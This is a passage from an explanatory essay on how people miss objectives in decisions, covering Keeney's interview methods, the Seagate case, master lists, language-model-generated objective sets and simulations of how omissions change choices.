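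According to the summary of Keeney's book, people also commonly notice gaps in the structure while drawing the diagrams and discover objectives they had missed. For example, a means objective that doesn't lead to any other objective suggests that the end it serves is missing from the list.

### Starting from values or from alternatives

*Techniques for Generating/Eliciting a Hierarchy or Network of Objectives* describes two ways to build a set of objectives, which Dennis Buede distinguished in 1986. In the top-down method, the analyst starts with the decision maker's overall objectives and divides them into parts. In the bottom-up method, the analyst starts with the alternatives. Keeney's interviews are mostly top-down, but they also use the bottom-up method when the interviewer asks what is good or bad about an option.

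Orfelio León's *Value-Focused Thinking versus Alternative-Focused Thinking* (1999) tested whether the starting point matters. In the first of two studies, two groups created a structure of objectives for the same decision problem, one starting from values and the other from alternatives, with 14 independent assessments in each group. Bond and colleagues cite the paper as showing that value-focused thinking produces a more inclusive picture of the decision.

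This supports Keeney's view, but 14 assessments per group is a small sample, and the size of the advantage could depend on how much the alternatives differ.

A more inclusive structure may not be closer to what a person wants, because people who start from values might add objectives they hardly care about or divide one concern into several entries. To find out whether they miss fewer of their own objectives, researchers would need to give both groups the same master list afterwards and compare their omission rates. The comparison is also only between two ways of starting, so it can't show how much a full interview with all nine devices would add.

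### Twelve executives at Seagate Software

The Seagate Software case shows what a full interview can produce. Seagate Technology announced in 1993 that it would build a software company by buying existing firms, but the firms it bought had different founders and no common aims. In 1995 Steve Luczo, whom Seagate had hired from the investment bank Bear Stearns to build the new company, began working with Keeney to write down the company's purpose.

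Keeney spoke separately to twelve executives for about an hour each. They included Seagate's chief executive, Al Shugart, as well as Luczo and several former owners of the acquired firms. He first asked each of them about their hopes, plans and objectives for the new company and noted every statement that implied an objective. He then asked about groups they had hardly mentioned, such as customers, shareholders, the parent company and society. He also asked what they personally hoped to achieve by being part of the company.

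Afterwards, each executive received a written list of their objectives and a draft network showing how these were related. Keeney invited them to change or add to the list and encouraged them to discuss it with others. He then pooled all twelve lists into the list of 39 specific objectives.

The average executive had named 14.17 of the 39 combined objectives, or 36%. The longest list covered 23 and the shortest covered eight. Only one executive named more than half, and two others named 19 each.

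Surprisingly, only six of the twelve named "increase shareholder value", only six gave a specific objective for value to customers, and only one gave a specific objective for society. Keeney's interviews covered all three subjects, so asking about a category evidently doesn't guarantee an answer that fits it. Some of the missing answers may have been recorded under other categories, since the one about the software business itself included "understand customer needs" and "have significant profits".

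Bond and colleagues argue that omissions were less likely here than in the student studies because the executives knew the business, had a strong reason to think carefully, were prompted with categories and had time to revise. This makes laziness a less plausible explanation for short lists. But Keeney did not ask a similar group of executives to write their objectives on a blank page, so we can't tell from this case how much the interviews helped.

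Executives may also have kept some objectives to themselves. Keeney's book discusses objectives that people hide because stating them publicly would harm them. A former owner who planned to leave within two years would have had little reason to tell a consultant working with Luczo. Private interviews make such admissions easier, but the executives knew that their answers would be used in a company document.

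According to Keeney's own summary of the Seagate project in MIT's *MCDM Applications Abstracts*, the interviews produced a list of issues and decision opportunities as well as objectives. Seagate used the objectives as a basis for discussing and drafting its vision and mission statements. Luczo wrote to Keeney that the work had helped to integrate the organization and guide its decisions. This is a client's testimony, and the case had no independent measure of whether the decisions improved.

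### How coverage grows with each executive

Bond and colleagues published a table showing which executives named which objectives. Readers can use it to calculate how many of the 39 objectives Keeney would have found if he had interviewed fewer people.

| Executives who named the objective | Number of objectives |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 7 |
| 3 | 6 |
| 4 | 2 |
| 5 | 8 |
| 6 | 8 |
| 7 | 3 |
| 9 | 2 |

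Suppose that Keeney had picked n of the twelve at random. An objective is missing from their combined list if none of them named it. The average share of the 39 that they would cover is

coverage(n) = 1 − (1/39) × Σ C(12 − kⱼ, n) / C(12, n)

Here kⱼ is the number of executives who named objective j, and the sum runs over all 39 objectives. C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b people from a, and is zero if b is larger than a. For example, three executives named "provide quality leadership". Of the 66 possible pairs of executives, 36 include none of those three, so two interviews would miss this objective 55% of the time.

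A simple formula can also estimate coverage from the average alone. If every executive had a 36% chance of naming any given objective, n executives would cover 1 − (1 − 0.36)ⁿ of the list. The next table compares the two.

| Executives interviewed | Objectives covered, on average | Share of the 39 | Simple formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.2 | 36% | 36% |
| 2 | 22.7 | 58% | 59% |
| 3 | 28.0 | 72% | 74% |
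| 4 | 31.4 | 80% | 83% |
| 5 | 33.7 | 86% | 89% |
| 6 | 35.2 | 90% | 93% |
| 8 | 37.3 | 96% | 97% |
| 12 | 39.0 | 100% | 99.5% |

The first few interviews add the most objectives. A second executive adds 8.5 on average, while a sixth adds only 1.6. Three people cover nearly three quarters of the list, twice as much as one person.

The simple formula is slightly too optimistic for most of the table because it treats all objectives as equally easy to think of. It gives every objective a 93% chance of being named by at least one executive in a group of six. Nine executives named "sustain growth", so any group of six is certain to include at least three of them. Only one named "recognize achievement", so a group of six has just a 50% chance of including that executive. These errors don't cancel out, because extra mentions of growth don't make up for missing recognition.

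The table understates this problem. Its list contains only what the twelve executives said, so the actual share has to reach 100% at twelve. If Keeney had drawn his interviewees from a much larger company where people named each of the 39 objectives at the same rates as the Seagate executives, six interviews would cover about 85% of the list and twelve about 95%. The simple formula gives 93% and 99.5%. Someone who used it to decide when to stop interviewing would stop too early, and the objectives they missed would mostly be ones that few people mention, which can still be important.

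The same data suggest that twelve interviews were enough at Seagate. Three of the 39 objectives came from a single executive, so leaving out one executive at random would have lost an average of a quarter of an objective (3/12). A thirteenth executive much like the others would probably have added about as little. A programmer or a customer might have added much more, because everyone Keeney interviewed was near the top of the company. The next section covers Swiss research on how many participants public decisions need.

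### Why 36% is not an omission rate

The executives' 36% is not comparable with the students' figure of a little under half. Bond and colleagues measured each student's list against the items that student had checked. They measured each executive's list against everything all twelve executives had said, which the group endorsed only as a whole.

The size of the group also affects the percentage. If Keeney had interviewed only two executives, their combined list would have had 22.7 objectives on average, and a typical executive's 14.17 would have been 62% of it. The figure would have been 51% with three executives and 40% with six. The share falls from 62% to 36% only because more colleagues add to the total, not because each executive remembers less.

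The executives must still have forgotten some of the missing 64%, since it is hard to believe that six executives of a shareholder-owned company did not care about shareholder value. But a sales manager who did not mention product standards may reasonably have thought of them as someone else's job. The case is good evidence that no single executive could state the company's objectives, but weaker evidence of how many of their own objectives the executives forgot.

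### Why groups should list first and talk later

Keeney advises against putting all twelve executives in one room, even though it could save time, because people would anchor on the first speakers' ideas. In the coverage calculation, three executives reach 72% of the list because they tend to name different things. If the second and third mostly elaborated on what the first had said, their combined list could be little better than one person's.

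Keeney (2012) applied the same principle to generating alternatives in *Value-Focused Brainstorming*. In ordinary brainstorming, a group calls out solutions to a stated problem. In Keeney's version, the organizers first state the objectives that a good solution should achieve, and each participant then writes down alternatives alone before the group discusses them.

HispanicAd's *How to make Brainstorming more Effective* illustrates this with the choice of a title for an article. The objectives might be to keep the title short, understandable and clever, and to tell readers what the article is about. Participants then write their own titles with those objectives in mind. Keeney suggests asking other people for objectives as well, since a list that omits the last of these would steer everyone towards clever titles that don't describe the article.

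In this method, people work individually on alternatives after the objectives have been set. A group that hasn't yet agreed on its objectives therefore needs to go through the sequence twice, first listing objectives separately and combining them, then doing the same with alternatives. Bergup, Finke and colleagues (2026) followed a similar order in *Value-focused modelling to generate alternatives*, working with eleven stakeholders on the energy supply of a German university campus. They drew the objectives from interviews and used them to guide a computer model, which generated 691 possible energy systems to be ranked according to the stakeholders' preferences.

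Listing objectives separately also keeps people from hiding what they want out of politeness. In an example from Keeney's book, one member of a couple suggests a restaurant to please the other, who accepts for the same reason, and they have dinner somewhere neither of them likes best. If both had first said what they wanted for themselves, they could have weighed the two answers and gone to the place they both preferred.

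## Ready-made lists from stakeholders and language models

The master list that researchers use to count missing objectives can also help people find them. When Ana, the hypothetical student choosing an internship, checks "is near family or friends", the researchers count an omission and Ana gains an objective she can use. She can then copy the items she checked onto her own list, cross out any that turn out not to matter to her, and compare the internships on what remains.

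A ready-made list takes less effort than written prompts or interviews, because people only have to recognize objectives rather than think of them. But it contains only the objectives its author included, and everyone gets the same list.

### Where the items come from

Bond and colleagues built their master lists from brainstorming and from what students told them. The Swiss maternity researchers used published studies, and Keeney pooled the answers from his Seagate interviews.

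A list can also grow while people are using it. In a study of the energy supply of a German university campus, Bergup and colleagues interviewed 16 stakeholders in their first round. They combined brainstorming with a master list that gave people ideas, and revised the list as the interviews went on. They then arranged the objectives in a hierarchy with 11 measures at its lowest level.

With this method, each person benefits from what earlier people said, but the first person sees the least complete list. If the fifteenth stakeholder raises a new objective, the first fourteen have had no chance to endorse it. That doesn't matter if the analyst only wants a complete set, but to learn how many people share each objective, the analyst also needs to show the early interviewees the final list.

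### Five wastewater decisions in Switzerland

The main test of a master list as a remedy is the Swiss wastewater survey by Haag and colleagues, which covered five decisions with an average of about 14 stakeholders each. The researchers tested three aids to simple brainstorming: category cues, a task that asked people to take other perspectives, and a master list. Only the master list substantially increased the number and breadth of objectives, raising the average number from 3.3 to 12.

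People may have selected some of the 12 objectives merely out of agreement, but even if that were true of a third of them, the master list would still have more than doubled the total.

Perspective-taking resembles one of Keeney's interview questions, so its weak result matters for interviewers too. It may have helped little because people can list another group's concerns only if they know them. A municipal engineer who has never spoken to a farmer about sewage sludge will get little from imagining the farmer's point of view. The result does not show that the question fails in an interview, because an interviewer could follow up with a more specific question, which is harder in an online survey.

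### Why category cues gave different results

In the 2010 experiments, MBA applicants who got category cues wrote longer lists but missed just as many objectives. The American and Swiss results differ on how much people write, but neither gives good reason to expect headings alone to make a first list more complete.

The difference in how much people wrote could come from how well they knew the subject. Anyone applying to business school has thought about tuition and rent, and can easily write both under "personal costs". Someone who has never considered how a sewage system affects society may think of nothing to write under "societal well-being". A master list doesn't have this problem because the specific effects are already written on it.

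This would also mean that the Swiss stakeholders had not simply forgotten their missing objectives. A hint that names no objective should help people recall objectives they already hold, but here it did little. Some stakeholders probably formed their objectives while reading the list, or just agreed with it. That may not matter much for a public decision. If a resident learns from the list that a treatment plant can recover phosphorus and decides this is worth having, that is a good objective.

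Motivation is another possible explanation. The headings that worked best in 2010 came with a warning that first lists are usually incomplete, and the students were doing a class assignment. Students who got the warning and a request for nine more objectives added more than those who got the warning and headings, so *Gamifying and evaluating problem structuring* (Aubert, McConville and colleagues, 2022), which shares an author with the wastewater survey, is not quite right to describe headings with a warning as the most effective technique in the 2010 study.

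### How many people a public decision needs

The stakeholders used the survey to produce 30 to 38 distinct objectives for each of the five decisions. Haag and colleagues found that five to nine participants were enough to generate all of them.

This number probably depends heavily on the master list. Suppose a decision has 34 objectives, the middle of the range, and each participant has the same chance of naming any of them. The formula from the Seagate case, 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, then gives the share that n participants would cover, where p is the share one participant names.

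| Participants | Brainstorming only (3.3 of 34 each) | With the master list (12 of 34 each) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 35% |
| 5 | 40% | 89% |
| 9 | 60% | 98% |
| 14 | 76% | over 99% |

With the master list, the formula roughly agrees with the Swiss result. With brainstorming alone, nine people would cover only about 60% of the objectives, and it would take about 38 people to reach 98%. Even these figures are optimistic, because some objectives are much harder to think of than others.

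People who choose from the same list also run out of new items to choose. The tenth participant can add something only by selecting an item that none of the first nine chose or by writing an objective not on the list. The survey is good evidence that nine people can find everything of interest on a master list, but weaker evidence that they can find everything that matters to a region, particularly if they overlook the same objectives that the list omits.

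Haag and colleagues recommend simple brainstorming followed by a master list, and point out that this needs no facilitator. That makes it much cheaper than twelve one-hour interviews with a consultant, and more practical when a decision affects hundreds of residents.

### A card game for generating objectives

People may skim a long list, especially if the subject doesn't interest them much. Aubert and colleagues therefore turned the wastewater objectives into a card game adapted from KlarText, a Swiss game about sustainability.

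Each player runs a rural municipality of about 3,000 people with an aging treatment plant. Players use employee cards to compete for situation cards. Each situation card has a story about a local resident on one side and an objective, such as high phosphorus recovery, on the other. The objective side also explains how well one of 11 technical options achieves that objective. Players score points by collecting three or more situation cards from the same category, so the winner has usually seen a wide range of objectives.

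Before they see any cards, players write down what they think matters in the decision. They update this list after reading their first hand and again after each round, then rank their final objectives. Players still brainstorm before reading other people's objectives, but they spread the reading over about five rounds.

Ten students at Uppsala University in Sweden tried the game in 2019. They found the rules difficult at first, and one student said the reading was "bad for the game, but good for the purpose of the game". Afterwards, Aubert and colleagues thought looser play with fewer rules might suit the task better.

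The pilot can't show whether the game helps people find objectives, because it had no control group. The researchers had planned to give other groups the same information in printed tables, but the pandemic stopped the workshops. That comparison would be worth making, because if a table works as well as the cards, organizers could skip explaining the rules.

### Why people should write their own list first

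A ready-made list can add to the objectives a person thinks of or replace them. Someone who reads 30 sensible objectives may feel that the list is complete, or may think only of similar ones. This is a form of anchoring, in which people stay close to whatever they saw first.

A simple calculation shows how much a person could lose. Let p be the share of their objectives that they would write down unaided, and q the share that the ready-made list contains. Assume that they check every item that applies to them, and that an objective is no more likely to be on the ready-made list if they would have thought of it anyway. Then

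share covered by both lists = 1 − (1 − p)(1 − q)

A person who reads the ready-made list first and adds nothing covers only q. The difference is p(1 − q), the share of objectives that would have come to mind but are not on the list. The table assumes that p is 50%.

| Share of the person's objectives on the ready-made list | Covered by that list alone | Covered by own list and that list | Loss from not writing first |
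|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 95% | 5 points |
| 70% | 70% | 85% | 15 points |
| 50% | 50% | 75% | 25 points |

Writing one's own list first therefore matters most when the ready-made list is poor. The real loss is probably smaller than the table suggests, because objectives that come easily to one person also tend to come easily to the list's author. But the loss may still include something important, since the objectives missing from a general list are often specific to one person's life.

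The closest experimental evidence on order comes from Qin, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Timing Matters*. They asked 60 people for ideas to support a health claim, for example that excessive daytime sleepiness makes certain conditions more likely. Half could use OpenAI's language model GPT-4 from the start. The other half could use it only after saving at least three ideas of their own. Those who began alone averaged 5.6 ideas, compared with 3.9 for the others, and their ideas overlapped less with the model's.

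The difference in the number of ideas narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.063). The design may also have favored the people who began alone, because getting a new tool after reaching the minimum of three ideas could have encouraged them to continue. Their first three ideas couldn't have borrowed from the model, so some of the difference in overlap was inevitable. Participants also listed arguments, such as one about sleepiness, rather than objectives. The experiment supports the advice to write first, but it does not show how many objectives people miss by ignoring it.

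*Timing Matters* also can't show whether a model's suggestions are better than none, because everyone eventually had access to the model. Testing that would require a group that worked alone throughout.

Advice for groups is similar. *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (2026) draws on five workshops in which 28 participants considered the possible effects of AI systems. It recommends that AI tools give hints rather than solutions early on, and step in only when people are stuck on one idea or have run out. The participants also wanted to come up with ideas themselves and leave the tedious parts to the software. This guidance comes from people who helped to design the tools, rather than from a measurement of how complete their lists were.

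### Objectives written by a language model

For many decisions, nobody has prepared a master list, but a language model can write one in seconds. Simon and Siebert tested how good such lists are for organizations and public bodies. They chose six published papers in which decision analysts had worked out objectives for real types of decisions, including evacuating large buildings, assessing junior soldiers and choosing which early-stage drugs to develop.

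The researchers described each decision to GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, in two separate prompts. In the simple prompt, they asked for a set of objectives that each began with "maximize" or "minimize". In the detailed prompt, they added Keeney's nine properties of a good set and told the model to leave out means objectives. They scored all 12 sets on each property, from 1 (strongly disagree that the set has it) to 7 (strongly agree). At least one of each original paper's authors then checked the scores.

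The objectives were mostly usable individually, with median scores of 6.25 for being understandable and 5 for being controllable, measurable and operational. The sets scored much lower, with medians of 2.75 for being complete and for being decomposable, and 2 for being concise. Most sets had 20 objectives, many of them means to the same end.

Completeness scores varied widely around the median. Four of the six decisions scored between 1.5 and 3.5, and the other two between 5 and 6. The lists for building evacuation, which scored lowest, left out the risk to rescuers, the effect on friends and relatives, and the disruption to the building's normal use. The lists for automated driving left out speed and comfort. The highest scores were for energy decisions in a defense department, where the published objectives came from public documents. Simon and Siebert suggest the model may have had access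 to those documents. If so, the result shows little about how the model would do on a decision that nobody has written about.

The detailed prompt made little difference. Compared with the simple prompt, it raised 15 of the 54 scores and lowered six, and ten of the increases were only half a point. The model also still produced means objectives despite the instruction to leave them out.

### Better prompting made the sets tidier

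Simon and Siebert then tried two techniques on two of the decisions, cybersecurity planning and drug development. The first, a form of step-by-step prompting, added Keeney's nine interview devices to the detailed prompt. In the second, they criticized the model's first set of objectives and asked for a revision, without revealing the answers. Each technique helped a little, and the two together helped more.

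| Property | Median of the original 12 sets | Cybersecurity, detailed prompt | Cybersecurity, with both techniques | Drug development, detailed prompt | Drug development, with both techniques |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essential | 3 | 2.5 | 5.5 | 4 | 5.5 |
| Controllable | 5 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 6 |
| Complete | 2.75 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4.5 |
| Measurable | 5 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| Operational | 5 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
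| Decomposable | 2.75 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 3 | 4.5 |
| Nonredundant | 3 | 2 | 5 | 2.5 | 5 |
| Concise | 2 | 2 | 4.5 | 2 | 5 |
| Understandable | 6.25 | 5 | 6.5 | 6.5 | 6 |

The researchers measured the gains with Cliff's delta, which is 0 when two groups of scores overlap completely and 1 when every score in one group is higher than every score in the other. It was 0.167 for step-by-step prompting, 0.231 for criticism and 0.386 for both together. Only an expert can write a useful critique, though. The researchers who criticized the sets also scored the revisions, so higher scores on the faults they had pointed out are to be expected.

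The techniques did much less for completeness, which rose by one point for cybersecurity and fell by half a point for drug development. With both techniques, each set had only six objectives. Such a set is better for an analyst who wants to put it straight into an additive value function, but it doesn't much help someone who wants reminders of what they have missed. That person may find 20 overlapping objectives more useful, because they can ignore the repeats and can get from a means objective to the end behind it by asking why it matters.

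Keeney drew the same distinction about the evacuation lists that scored 1.5 for completeness. He told Simon and Siebert that both were "better than most individuals could create", but that neither was fit for a quality decision analysis because they mixed means with ends. A list can fall far short of what experts produce and still include many items that one person would have missed.

None of this tests personal decisions. Simon and Siebert avoided them because people's preferences differ and there is no agreed set of objectives to compare a list with. They think a model can help individuals too, which is plausible, but their scores don't measure what share of Ana's own objectives a model's list would contain.

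### Combining people and models

Simon and Siebert recommend dividing the work between people and a model:

1. People brainstorm objectives, and the model separately produces its own set. People go first so that the model's objectives don't anchor them.
2. People merge the two sets, keeping an objective that appears in only one of them if it is essential and not redundant.
3. The model improves the wording and measurability of each objective. People then combine overlapping objectives and remove means objectives, rejecting any of the model's changes that make the set worse.
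4. People check the whole set against the decision. If several people share the decision, they discuss the set and confirm it together.

The researchers demonstrated the steps with the defense energy decision. They invented a human list of nine objectives, and the model wrote a list of 12. They kept the six objectives that appeared on both lists, one more from the human list (using less energy), and two more from the model's list (protecting the energy supply from hostile interference and reducing the logistical burden). They then merged, reworded or removed several of these nine and ended with six.

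The model added little to the final set in this example. The researchers merged its objective about hostile interference into a broader one about vulnerability, and dropped the one about logistics because other objectives covered it. But their own list, which they had written only as an illustration, was already fairly broad. A person who began with three objectives might have gained much more from the model.

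The example also shows that the second step, merging the lists, can remove objectives. The human list included creating domestic energy jobs and avoiding political friction, and the researchers kept neither as a separate objective. Jobs may come under "net economic impact" in the final set, but political friction does not appear. In a real decision, someone who cared about political friction would want to know who had removed it and why.

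### Newer models and newer tests

Simon and Siebert tested GPT-4o mini, which was a small model even then, and much stronger models have since replaced it. The results were broadly similar when they ran some of the prompts on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-2, but those models are also out of date. *Where AI Ends, Human Expertise Begins* (2026), a news release from Siebert's institution, MCI, repeats that people must decide what matters, but describes only the original tests. Nobody appears to have published the same scoring for a 2026 model.

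As models improve, they are likely to follow instructions better, so they should repeat fewer objectives and include fewer means when told to leave them out. They may still miss objectives peculiar to one person, because no model can know that Ana wants to be near her parents unless she has said something that suggests it.

*CritLens* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes software that helps people choose products, hotels or restaurants. A language model first drafts a set of criteria for the decision. The software then matches these criteria to passages from customer reviews and shows the user which passages fit none of them, so that the user can add criteria for subjects the model missed. In the paper's two case studies, the model's first set of criteria covered less than 60% of the review passages.

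That figure shows that a model's first list can leave out many things that other buyers cared enough to write about. It doesn't measure the share of the user's own criteria that the list omits. An uncovered passage may be about something the user doesn't care about, such as a reviewer's quarrel with a delivery driver, and a very important criterion may appear in only one review.

A head of procurement whom Wu and colleagues interviewed similarly complained that the analyses of product reviews the team got from ChatGPT were "too generic", with points about reasonable prices and good quality but none of the details the manager cared about. A list for "choosing a printer" could easily miss what a particular team needs. The same manager pointed out that a design team needs accurate color, while a finance department may care more about fast double-sided printing.

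Reviews help because they describe particular events. In an example from the paper, a buyer reads that a printer's driver stopped working after a Mac update and realizes that compatibility is essential. Keeney's questions about problems and consequences have the same aim, but reviews can raise problems that the buyer has never had. Reviews are less useful for a decision such as Ana's, because much of what matters to her concerns her own life rather than the quality of the internship.

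### Who decides what enters the list

The author of a list influences the result even when people are free to reject any item. Aubert and colleagues noticed that the master list behind their card game had more objectives about environmental protection than about other subjects, and thought this might lead players to write more environmental objectives. They were not too concerned, because a later step would select the most important ones. But if the extra objectives remain after that step, the splitting bias could give the environment too much weight.

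A system that tries to correct an imbalance in someone's list can also go wrong, because the gap may be deliberate. In *Why This and Not That?*, Tarvirdians, Hung and Oertel (2026) studied 62 people facing a big life decision. The participants first wrote down their thoughts unaided, then talked to a software agent that sorted the thoughts into three kinds: feelings and values, outside circumstances, and past experience. The agent pointed out the imbalance and asked the person to explain it, instead of steering the conversation towards the least covered kind as it normally would.

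The researchers collected 232 explanations. In 27.6%, people said they had chosen what to focus on, as in "my personal experience is most important". In another 19.8%, people described a personal habit, such as rationalizing negative emotions instead of confronting them. People could give no reason in only 6.9%. So a person who lists nothing under a heading may have forgotten that side of the decision, be avoiding it, or have considered it and found that it doesn't matter.

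As with the poster buyers' accounts of their omissions, people may have invented these explanations when asked for them. One researcher sorted the answers, and four language models that re-sorted them agreed only moderately with the researcher. The participants were also listing thoughts of every kind, not just objectives. Even so, the study is a good reason to ask people about a gap before filling it. A master list already does this in a simple way, because leaving an item unchecked takes no effort, whereas a conversational agent that keeps returning to the same subject makes it harder to say no.

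A model's suggestions might also change how important people think their objectives are. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, asked 200 American adults to advise strangers with real dilemmas, such as whether to take a better job in another city when a partner wanted to stay. Some participants first discussed a dilemma for up to ten minutes with GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 3 Flash. The researchers told the models to help people think without recommending anything or promoting any values. The other participants read a fixed AI-written summary of the considerations.

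Everyone then completed a questionnaire about their own values. Compared with the readers, people who had talked to a model gave more weight to personal aims, such as achievement, relative to social ones, such as caring for others. The difference was 0.31 to 0.43 points on a six-point scale, roughly a third to half of a standard deviation. It had almost disappeared by the next dilemma, which participants handled without AI.

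The shift is modest and brief, and it concerns general values rather than the objectives in a person's own decision. But when people use a model to find objectives, it could matter whether they list their own first. Every conversation in the study began with a prewritten message asking the model for the main considerations, so the model named some before the participant had written any advice. Rahman and colleagues did not test whether people who first write down their own considerations would shift less. Since the effect faded quickly, a person who has just used a model to add to a list could wait before rating how important each item is.

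## How missing objectives affect alternatives and choices

Someone who leaves out half of their objectives may still choose the option they would have chosen with a full list. Bond and colleagues admitted in 2008 that they had no direct evidence that omissions make decisions worse, because they had studied how people list objectives and not what people then choose. They inferred the harm from the widespread belief that people decide better when they consider their objectives. They also cited a 1998 article in which Paul Nutt found that organizations make better decisions when they use more criteria, and that firms often use too few. But organizations that use more criteria may also be more careful in other ways, which could explain their better decisions.

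Bond and colleagues expected a missing fundamental objective to distort the comparison of alternatives, and a missing means objective to make it harder to think of new alternatives. We can work out when the comparison goes wrong with simple arithmetic, but we need experiments to find out whether objectives help people think of alternatives.

### When an omission reverses a choice

Suppose Ana, the invented student from earlier sections, has been offered internships A and B. Only three objectives matter to her: pay, new skills and the chance of a job offer after graduation. She writes down pay and skills but forgets the job offer.

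| | Pay | Skills | Job offer | Score without the job offer | Score with all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | | |
| Internship A | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.75 | 0.53 |
| Internship B | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.65 | 0.71 |

When Ana lists only two objectives and gives each a weight of 0.5, A scores 0.75 and B scores 0.65. With all three objectives, B scores higher, at 0.71 to A's 0.53.

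To see when this happens in general, split the difference between two additive scores into a part for the listed objectives and a part for the omitted ones:

V(A) − V(B) = Σ wᵢ[vᵢ(A) − vᵢ(B)] over listed objectives + Σ wᵢ[vᵢ(A) − vᵢ(B)] over omitted objectives

Call the two sums the listed gap and the omitted gap. If A leads on the listed objectives, the omission reverses the choice only when B leads on the omitted objectives by a larger amount. For Ana, using the full weights:

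listed gap = 0.3 × (0.9 − 0.6) + 0.3 × (0.6 − 0.7) = 0.06

omitted gap = 0.4 × (0.2 − 0.8) = −0.24

B's weighted lead on the job offer is four times A's weighted lead on everything else, so it could have been much smaller and still reversed the choice. If the job offer has a weight of 0.4, a lead of just over 0.15 is enough, because 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.06, which equals A's weighted lead. If B keeps its lead of 0.6 and pay and skills share the remaining weight equally, the job offer needs a weight of only about 0.14. A fairly minor objective can therefore reverse a choice if the alternatives differ a lot on it, while a very important one makes no difference if they perform equally well on it.

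An omission is also harmless when the option that does better on the listed objectives also does better on the missing one. Suppose the better-paying firm, A, also tends to hire its interns, so that it scores 0.8 on the job offer and B scores 0.2. A wins by 0.77 to 0.47 with all three objectives and by 0.75 to 0.65 without the job offer. Ana picks the firm with better job prospects because it pays well, although she never considered her prospects. But she can't tell from her own list whether she is in this situation or the previous one.

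Suppose that someone choosing between two alternatives omits objectives that carry as much weight as the listed ones, and that how well an alternative does on the listed objectives is unrelated to how well it does on the omitted ones. The alternative that is better on the listed objectives is then worse on the omitted ones half of the time. In half of those cases, the difference on the omitted objectives is the larger one, so the omission reverses one choice in four.

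If the objectives are correlated, the answer changes. For scores that follow a bell curve,

share of choices reversed = arccos(r) / 180°

where r is the correlation between the listed gap and the full difference in score. The table applies this to a person with six equally weighted objectives who lists three of them.

| Correlation between any two objectives | r | Choices reversed |
|---|---|---|
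| 0.5 | 0.94 | 12% |
| 0 | 0.71 | 25% |
| −0.11 | 0.54 | 32% |

These figures are for randomly chosen pairs of alternatives and people who choose by adding up a score. They also count every reversal the same, although many reversals happen when the two alternatives are almost equally good and the mistake matters little.

### Simulations of missing attributes

Researchers have simulated choices with some attributes missing to measure how much harm these mistakes do. An attribute is the measure an analyst uses to score an alternative on an objective, such as dollars per hour for pay.

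F. Hutton Barron and Don Kleinmuntz published an early simulation in 1986, and Barron followed it with another in 1987. Fasolo, McClelland and Todd (2005), in *Escaping the Tyranny of Choice*, describe the set-up. The data were ratings of 15 US cities as places to live, on nine attributes that included climate, housing, crime and education. All nine had equal weight. The researchers chose the best city using only some of the attributes, then used all nine to work out how good that city really was. Their measure was the proportion of value lost:

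proportion of value lost = [V(best) − V(chosen)] / [V(best) − V(worst)]

The loss is 0 if the incomplete list leads to the best city and 1 if it leads to the worst. Fasolo and colleagues report that leaving out attributes could raise the loss substantially. Barron and his coauthors concluded that using a rough stand-in for an important attribute is better than leaving the attribute out.

This was a hard test for short lists because the attributes were mostly negatively correlated, so a city that did well on one tended to do badly on others, and because the equal weights made every missing attribute as important as the ones that remained. In 1999 Barron and Bruce Barrett repeated the exercise with unequal weights. The losses were smaller when the short list contained the most important attributes, but they became negligible only when almost all the attributes were on it.

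Fasolo and colleagues then varied both conditions in their own simulation. Each simulated shopper chose among 21 products with six attributes, using between one and five of the attributes. The attributes were positively correlated (0.5) in one set of products and negatively correlated (−0.11) in another. A third set used data on real digital cameras, whose attribute correlations averaged zero. They ran 1,000 simulations for each combination of product set and weights, and counted a choice as reasonable if the proportion of value lost was below 0.1.

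| | Equal weights | Unequal weights |
|---|---|---|
| Positive correlations | One or two attributes are enough | The most important attribute is enough |
| Negative correlations | Five of the six are necessary | The most important attribute is enough |

With equal weights, the cameras also required five of the six attributes. An average correlation of zero evidently gives little protection if strong positive and strong negative correlations cancel out.

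A person who lists half of their objectives would have three of the six. That is plenty in three of the four cells but too few in the fourth, so whether three objectives are enough for a real decision depends on which cell it resembles.

Among the options a person seriously considers, scores on different objectives are probably often negatively correlated. Once the person has rejected every option that another beats on all counts, each remaining option is better than any other in at least one respect, so choosing between them requires a trade-off. For example, Ana is unlikely to agonize over two internships if one is better in every way.

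The result for unequal weights is less reassuring than it seems. Fasolo and colleagues used a formula that gives the most important of six attributes a weight of 0.41 and the least important 0.03. In earlier research on 61 sets of objectives from real decision analyses, Marttunen and colleagues found that the highest weight was usually between 0.1 and 0.25. Many of those sets probably had more than six objectives, which lowers every weight, but the comparison suggests that one objective rarely dominates as much as it did in the simulation.

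In the simulation, the shoppers who weighted attributes unequally also always knew which attribute was most important and used it first. In the 2008 studies of business-school choice, 10% of the students in one group and 35% in the other had not written down the objective they later ranked first. We can therefore learn little about those students from the simulation.

A loss of 0.1 isn't always trivial either. It means a tenth of the difference in value between the best and worst options, which is small among yogurts but could be large among jobs. With only two options, choosing the worse one always gives a loss of 1, even when they are almost equally good, so the measure suits choices among many options better than a choice like Ana's.

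In *Consequences of Missing Objectives in Applications of Multiattribute Utility Analysis*, Kusumastuti and John (2024) did the same kind of exercise with published analyses of real decisions in fields such as energy planning, conservation and disaster management. They removed some of the objectives and checked whether the top choice changed, how much value it lost and how the ranking of the alternatives shifted. The harm was "highly variable" and depended mainly on the correlations between attributes, how close and how spread out the alternatives were, and how steeply the weights fell from the most to the least important objective.

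In Ana's choice, correlations between objectives affect whether the missing objectives favor the same option as the listed ones. The closeness of the alternatives affects how large a lead the missing objectives have to overcome, and the weights affect how much difference they can make. Forgetting objectives is therefore riskiest when the options are close on the listed objectives and the missing ones conflict with them. The evidence doesn't support a general claim that forgetting half of one's objectives ruins a decision, or that it doesn't matter.

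### Objectives as prompts for alternatives

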